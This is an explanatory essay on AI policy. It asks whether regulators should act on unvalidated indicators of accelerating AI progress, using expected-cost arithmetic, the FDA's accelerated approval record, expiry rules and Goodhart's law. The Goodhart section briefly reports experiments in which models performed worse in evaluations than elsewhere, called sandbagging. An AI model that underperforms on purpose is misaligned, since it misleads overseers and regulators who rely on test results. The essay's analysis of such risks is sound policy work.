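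The published debate concerns evidence for AI policy in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. It makes no policy recommendations, and neither it nor the main participants in the debate discuss how good a measured rate of change must be before anyone acts on it. Their arguments therefore apply to pace thresholds only by extension.

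### The case for validating first

An unvalidated trigger can lead a regulator to investigate the wrong company. Suppose the regulator has only enough staff to investigate one company at a time. If one company's scores jump because test questions leaked, the regulator may spend months investigating it while another company's models become much better at cyberattacks.

False alarms also damage a rule's credibility. Suppose a company's progress doubles in 5% of years, and an indicator detects 80% of these doublings but gives a false alarm in 20% of other years. Correct alarms then occur in 4% of years and false ones in 19%, so 83% of alarms are false. After a few false alarms, companies would contest the rule, and officials might hesitate to enforce it when an alarm was correct.

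A poor indicator may be hard to replace once it is in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that policymakers' early design choices can have lasting effects on how later systems develop. Training compute is one indicator that has become less useful. Some rules use it to decide which models need risk management, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers.

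Weak indicators also leave room for abuse. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that a poorly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the scale. Officials using an indicator like that could choose whichever scale justified slowing a favoured company's rival.

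The more careful advocates of this view demand strong evidence only for some measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who argue that risks should meet a high standard of evidence to justify "highly committal policy". A halt to training would qualify, but a duty to report test results probably would not.

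### The case for acting first

Full validation may take too long. Schultzberg's simulations suggested that a dependable rule needs data from hundreds of past changes, and the measured pace of AI progress has clearly changed only once or twice. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and build ever better successors. Based on historical estimates for three areas of AI research, they calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck emerged. They stress that the data are limited, but if they are right, a year-long validation study at that pace would span as much progress as ten years at today's pace.

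A lack of past harm is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986. If every launch had a 7% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still have been more likely than not.

The companies that a pace threshold would restrict also hold much of the data needed to validate it, such as scores for unreleased models. If the threshold took effect only after validation, a company could postpone it by withholding the data. Casper and colleagues recount how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more research. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Such demands can also stop useless rules, so "always"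 is too strong, but companies facing restrictions do have an incentive to delay them.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to introduce process rules, such as registration, risk assessments and incident reports, because these produce the missing evidence. They defend compute thresholds on these grounds. If a threshold wrongly requires a company to register a model, the company only has some extra paperwork.

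By the same reasoning, a fast rise in an unvalidated index could trigger a requirement that a company let outside evaluators rerun its old and new models under the same conditions. The results would help show whether the index works. However, this access burdens a company more than registration does, since it can expose commercial secrets.

### What a demand for 95% confidence assumes

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10 if a threshold has really been crossed. If p is the chance of a real crossing, waiting has an expected cost of 10p. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

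p > C / L = 1/10

where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent. At p = 30%, waiting costs 3 on average, three times as much as acting. A regulator who insisted on being 95% sure would wait anyway.

Insisting on 95%, even as scientific caution, involves a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does. In this example, a false alarm wastes 1 unit, while a missed crossing loses 9 units more than the precaution would have. Waiting for 95% makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed crossing, and here it is a ninth as bad.

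*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends acting when confidence in the evidence exceeds a threshold that depends on the stakes and on which error would be worse. Organisations should set this threshold in advance. Srivastava and Sah do not specify how to calculate confidence, which is the difficult part for an indicator that nobody has validated.

A statistical test at 95% confidence limits how often an alarm sounds when nothing has changed. It doesn't give the chance that a particular alarm is real, which also depends on how common real crossings are. If they occur in 5% of years, the precaution isn't worth taking without an alarm, because it requires a chance of at least 10%. An alarm raises the chance above 10% if it is more than about 2.1 times as likely in a year with a crossing as in a year without one.

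The indicator that detected 80% of doublings and gave false alarms in 20% of other years easily meets this condition, with a ratio of 4. Only 17% of its alarms are correct, but they still justify the precaution. If it gave false alarms in 50% of other years, the ratio would be 1.6 and its alarms would not justify the precaution. Regulators therefore need some evidence of how often an indicator is wrong before they rely on it, but that evidence can fall far short of proof.

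### Costly and irreversible measures

A more costly measure requires a higher chance that the crossing is real. The costs in this table are invented, and the avoidable loss is still 10.

| Measure | Cost | Chance of a real crossing needed |
|---|---|---|
| An extra report to the regulator | 0.1 | 1% |
| Closer monitoring of AI used in research | 1 | 10% |
| A six-month pause in training | 6 | 60% |

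An indicator can therefore be good enough to justify one measure but not another. If every doubling led to the loss, the rough 40% to 56% chance that Anthropic's progress had doubled would justify the first two measures but not the pause. If only one doubling in five led to the loss, a 50% chance of a doubling would mean a 10% chance of the loss, and even the case for closer monitoring would be borderline.

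If each false alarm causes a further loss of 1 because people take the next alarm less seriously, the chance required to justify closer monitoring rises from 10% to 18%.

A very large loss has the opposite effect and can make the indicator irrelevant. If the avoidable loss were 1,000, the precaution would be worth taking even at a 0.1% chance of a crossing. With real crossings in 5% of years, the regulator should therefore keep the precaution in place permanently, whatever the indicator shows. But the harm from a precaution can also be large. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that faster AI progress could bring medical cures sooner, so a long delay might lead to more deaths.

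Whether a precaution can be reversed matters as much as its cost. Suppose an alarm has a 20% chance of being real, and a six-month study will determine whether it is. The precaution costs 0.5 during the study and 0.5 afterwards, and prevents any loss that has not yet happened.

| Policy | Expected cost if half the loss would occur during the study | Expected cost if a tenth would |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 2 | 2 |
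| Wait for the study, then act if the alarm was real | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Act now, and stop if the alarm was false | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Act now, with no way to stop | 1 | 1 |

Acting now is better than waiting if more than a quarter of the loss would occur during the study. If the measure is irreversible, the threshold rises to 45%. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies' safety frameworks include deleting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), while others only include pausing development. A company can resume development after a false alarm, but it can't recover deleted weights. An unvalidated indicator may therefore justify pausing development but not deleting weights.

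A pause is not fully reversible either, because competitors may use the time to overtake the company.

### Accelerated drug approval

The FDA has allowed provisional use of surrogates since 1992. Under its accelerated approval programme, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. The programme began during the AIDS epidemic, when many patients would have died waiting for data on survival.

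Confirmation has often failed or come late. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. Only 43% showed a benefit in survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, but the FDA gave 63% regular approval, often because the drug had improved another surrogate measure, such as the time before a tumour grows. Companies withdrew 22%, and the other 15% were still waiting for a decision after a median of 6.3 years.

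Delays were common outside cancer as well. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by then had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of these had missed a planned completion date. Drugs can also stay on sale for years after failing a confirmatory trial. The FDA gave Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023.

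Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and by making it faster to withdraw approval. A regulator that uses an AI indicator provisionally could copy both reforms by requiring the validation study to start before the indicator first triggers any action, and by ending the indicator's use automatically if the study fails or misses its deadline.

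The FDA's accelerated approval of drugs is an imperfect precedent for two reasons. A confirmatory trial can recruit thousands of patients, but no one can create thousands of separate changes in the pace of AI progress to test an indicator against. The FDA also uses early evidence to lift a restriction, whereas an AI company would usually use it to impose one. A misleading surrogate therefore leaves patients taking a drug that doesn't help them, while a false alarm from an AI indicator burdens the developer and its customers with an unnecessary precaution.

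### Tightening precautions but not relaxing them

Given this difference, decision-makers could use an unvalidated indicator to tighten precautions but never to relax them. In the earlier example, a false alarm wastes 1, but a wrongly relaxed precaution could allow a loss of 10. Low scores are also poor evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks may be high even when testers searching for a model's weaknesses find none.

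Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers did not need proof that the models were dangerous before adding these safeguards.

A rule that can only tighten precautions will eventually tighten them by mistake, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated checks. Companies therefore need a way to have a precaution lifted, such as a review using better evidence than the indicator that triggered it.

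The reviewers would have to decide what happens if the better evidence is also inconclusive. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contrasts schemes that trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk appears with schemes that require developers to show that a model is safe before release. Missing evidence favours the developer under the first kind of scheme but not under the second. The second kind could be impossible to satisfy for a threshold on pace, because a company whose acceleration ratio had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 could not show that the ratio was below 2, even if it was. In that case, the precaution should either impose a small enough burden to stay in place for a long time or end on a fixed date.

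Bommasani and co-authors also called in their 2024 article for a blueprint that maps possible conditions to policy responses. Transformer likened this to the "if-then commitments" in companies' safety policies, which specify safeguards for a model that reaches a certain capability. One advantage of this approach is that people who disagree about when a condition will be met can still agree on the response.

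When an indicator raises an alarm, the first response can be a better test rather than a restriction. According to Bengio and colleagues, the AI company Magic sets thresholds on ordinary capability benchmarks, and crossing one can lead to tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose an alarm has a 17% chance of being real, and a follow-up test comes back positive for 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, a positive result raises the chance that the alarm is real to 79%, and a negative result lowers it to 2%. A company that imposed the more burdensome restriction only after a positive result would do so for about one alarm in five.

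### Requiring several indicators to agree

A regulator could also act only when several indicators agree. Suppose two indicators each detect 80% of real crossings and give false alarms in 20% of years without a crossing, and their errors are independent. Crossings occur in 5% of years, and the precaution costs 1, as before.

| Act when | Crossings detected | False alarms | Yearly cost if the loss is 10 | Yearly cost if the loss is 50 |
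|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator gives an alarm | 80% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Both give an alarm | 64% | 4% | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Either gives an alarm | 96% | 36% | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Acting only when both alarms agree gives the lowest total loss if a missed crossing causes a loss of 10, but the highest if it causes a loss of 50, because this policy misses over a third of the real crossings. A regulator worried about a severe loss should therefore act on either alarm, at least when the precaution is this minor.

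Agreement between indicators is also weaker evidence when they share errors, as Epoch's index and METR's time horizons may. Pairing a coding index with expert ratings of research plans would be better, since leaked coding problems would not affect the ratings.

### Expiry dates and re-testing

Srivastava and Sah count "temporal validity" among the six properties that evidence about an AI system needs, meaning that it must still be current when someone relies on it. For a test result below a danger threshold, a simple expiry rule is

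time until expiry = distance below the threshold / fastest plausible rate of progress

If a company's best model scores 6 points below the threshold and the index rises by 15 points a year, the result remains valid for about five months. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, that falls to two and a half months, and at 2.8 times, the upper end of METR's interval for Anthropic, it falls to seven weeks. The regulator should use a high estimate of the rate, because testing too soon usually does little harm.

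Evidence about a model can expire even if the model has not changed, because users may find better tools or new ways around its safeguards. Evidence that an indicator works also needs an expiry date, and should expire early if evaluators change the test or developers adopt a new training method.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks companies to run lighter evaluations between full risk assessments, at points they can define by time, computing power, stage of development or user access. For their most capable models on the market, companies must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

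When AI progress speeds up, more of it goes unexamined during a six-month interval between tests, so regulators could halve the interval whenever an index seems to be rising twice as fast as before. This would be a good first use for an unvalidated indicator, because a false alarm would only cause an extra round of tests. Detecting the faster pace would still take months.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, means that a threshold on an AI indicator gives developers a reason to change the indicator without changing the capability or risk it stands for.

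An acceleration ratio is unusually easy to change. Suppose a company's index score rose from 100 to 115 in the baseline year and then to 145 in the following year. The gains are 15 and 30, so the ratio is 2. If the company retests the model from the end of the baseline year with better tools and it scores 118, the gains become 18 and 27 and the ratio falls to 1.5. Retesting that model may be reasonable, but the company would still have a reason to retest only that one.

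A company could also give its newest model less computing power during tests, spread its reported gains over two years, or concentrate on abilities that the index doesn't cover. Requiring two indicators to agree would make evasion easier, since the company would only have to keep one of them low. Models may also lower their own scores. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than in other settings, which is called sandbagging.

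Companies often want high scores to attract customers, and may train models on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark. A pace threshold based on that benchmark would also give them a reason to lower the score, with unpredictable results. The risk of distorted scores is greatest for public tests, because developers can practise on them. Bengio and colleagues report that xAI bases its risk thresholds on scores from public benchmarks.

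A company may also respond by measuring less. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice telling companies not to write down dangers, because opponents could use the documents in court. If an internal index could trigger a costly restriction, managers would have a similar reason to stop updating it. A duty to keep and report the measurements would remove that option.

Some validation of an indicator can only happen while it is in use, because measures often become less reliable once people have a reason to influence them (Goodhart's law). A study done before adoption can show whether the indicator tracked capability when no decisions depended on it, but not whether it will still do so once companies want a particular result.

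To detect whether a company is managing its score, evaluators could keep a second index that triggers no rules and uses tasks developers haven't seen. Suppose both indices rose by 15 points a year before the rule took effect. If the official index then rose by 12 and the second by 24, the regulator should suspect that the company was managing its score or that the indices had begun to measure different things. Random audits of models that score below the threshold would also help.

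### Proposals to limit the pace

No government is known to have proposed a legal threshold on the rate of AI progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, come close to recommending one. They suggest that policymakers consider making continued development or deployment depend on conditions, such as a limit on how much capabilities can increase within a given period. They don't specify which indicator to use, how large an increase to allow or how long the period should be.

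The length of the period matters because of measurement error. Suppose a regulator limits a company to a gain of 20 points a year on an index with a minimal detectable change of 5.5 points, like the earlier example test. The regulator could enforce a yearly limit against large violations, but the company could make the whole year's gain in a single week, which the limit should prevent. A limit of 5 points a quarter would prevent that jump, but it is smaller than the minimal detectable change.

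Chan, Winter and colleagues prioritize finding out what is happening inside AI companies. They argue that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. They suggest standard reports to governments and outside auditors on how much research AI carries out and how fast algorithms are improving. Companies might also have to let independent evaluators work inside them.

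They also recommend preparing restrictions in advance and activating them as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. A government could do this by requiring reports now and passing a limit on pace that takes effect only when certain conditions are met. The law could name the indicator, the baseline period and the required probability that a crossing is real before anyone knows which company will reach the limit first.
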